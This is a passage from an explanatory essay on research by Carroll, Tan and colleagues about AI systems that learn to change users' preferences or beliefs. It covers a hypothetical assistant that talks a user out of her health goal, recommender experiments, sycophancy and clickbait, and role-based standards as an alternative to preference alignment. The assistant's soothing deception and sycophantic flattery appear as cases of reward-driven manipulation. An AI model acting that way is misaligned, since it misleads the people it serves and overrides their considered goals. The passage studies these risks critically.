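In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food, and she ends up content. The assistant was rewarded in training for her satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than urging her to eat well.

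At least three things could have happened to her. The assistant may have convinced her that fast food is harmless, so she still wants to be healthy but now has a false belief. She may know the risks and no longer mind them, which is a change of preference. Or she may still want to eat well but have stopped arguing with an assistant that never helps. Her orders look the same in each case. A worrying blood test would probably change her orders if she has a false belief, and switching to a more helpful assistant would probably change them if she has given up arguing. Neither is likely to make much difference if she has stopped caring about her health.

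Methods that learn reward functions from feedback mostly don't separate these causes, so Carroll and colleagues use the broad term "cognitive state". They think it would be strange to count a change of belief alone as a change in the reward function, or to say that someone's preferences have changed because they've just eaten breakfast and don't want another. If a designer could model beliefs separately, the system could judge each action by what Alice would think if her beliefs were correct, so it would gain nothing by deceiving her. That wouldn't settle the case in which she knows the risks and has stopped caring.

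### Evidence from recommenders and language models

Bob, Derek and Diana show that an objective can reward unwanted influence, but they don't show that any existing system exerts it. In 2022, Carroll and a different group of colleagues ran experiments with simulated users whose preferences changed in response to recommendations. The researchers had to infer those preferences, and how they changed, from the users' histories. Such a simulation can show what a recommender would learn if people changed in the way the programmers assumed, but it can't show that people change that way. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders in use had learned harmful long-term strategies.

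They do cite documented cases that fit their theory, including clickbait and sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. Both suggest that systems learn to win approval in ways that don't serve people, but they are weaker evidence that systems change people's preferences. A sycophantic model adapts its answers to the user's opinions, so those opinions may not change, though constant agreement might entrench them. Clickbait changes how much people trust the recommendations, which is closer to a change of belief than of preference.

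To show that a system changed someone's preferences, researchers would have to know how those preferences would have developed without it. Studies of social media have approximated this with alternatives such as a chronological feed, a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. The choice of alternative can change the answer. For example, a recommender might show someone more political anger than a chronological feed would, but less than a rival's recommender would. Researchers would also have to check whether the change lasts after the person stops using the system, because someone who returns to their old habits may only have been choosing from what the system offered.

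### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Preferences may be the wrong target if no formula for combining a person's preferences is satisfactory. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences depend too much on time and context to guide a system with a broad range of tasks. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

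The proposal offers a way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by considering the modeller's role, which the numbers leave out. People hire a trainer to push them when they don't feel like exercising, so nudging Diana is part of the job, but they don't ask a video recommender to change their view of the world.

Roles give less guidance to a general assistant, which may be a trainer at one time and a source of news at another. It is also unclear what a good assistant would do for Alice, because people disagree about whether a good human assistant would keep the promise she asked for or respect what she wants now. Tan and colleagues expect such disagreements and favour settling them by agreement rather than by adding up preferences, but they describe their paper as a research agenda and keep its arguments brief.

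A system that follows a role's standards would still need to model preferences. To order dinner for Alice, an assistant has to predict what she would like, and to avoid manipulating her, it needs some idea of how its suggestions affect her. The people who negotiate these standards have preferences too, and the systems they are negotiating about may already have influenced them. If most of a recommender's users have become conspiracy theorists, they may agree on a standard that requires it to show them more conspiracy theories.
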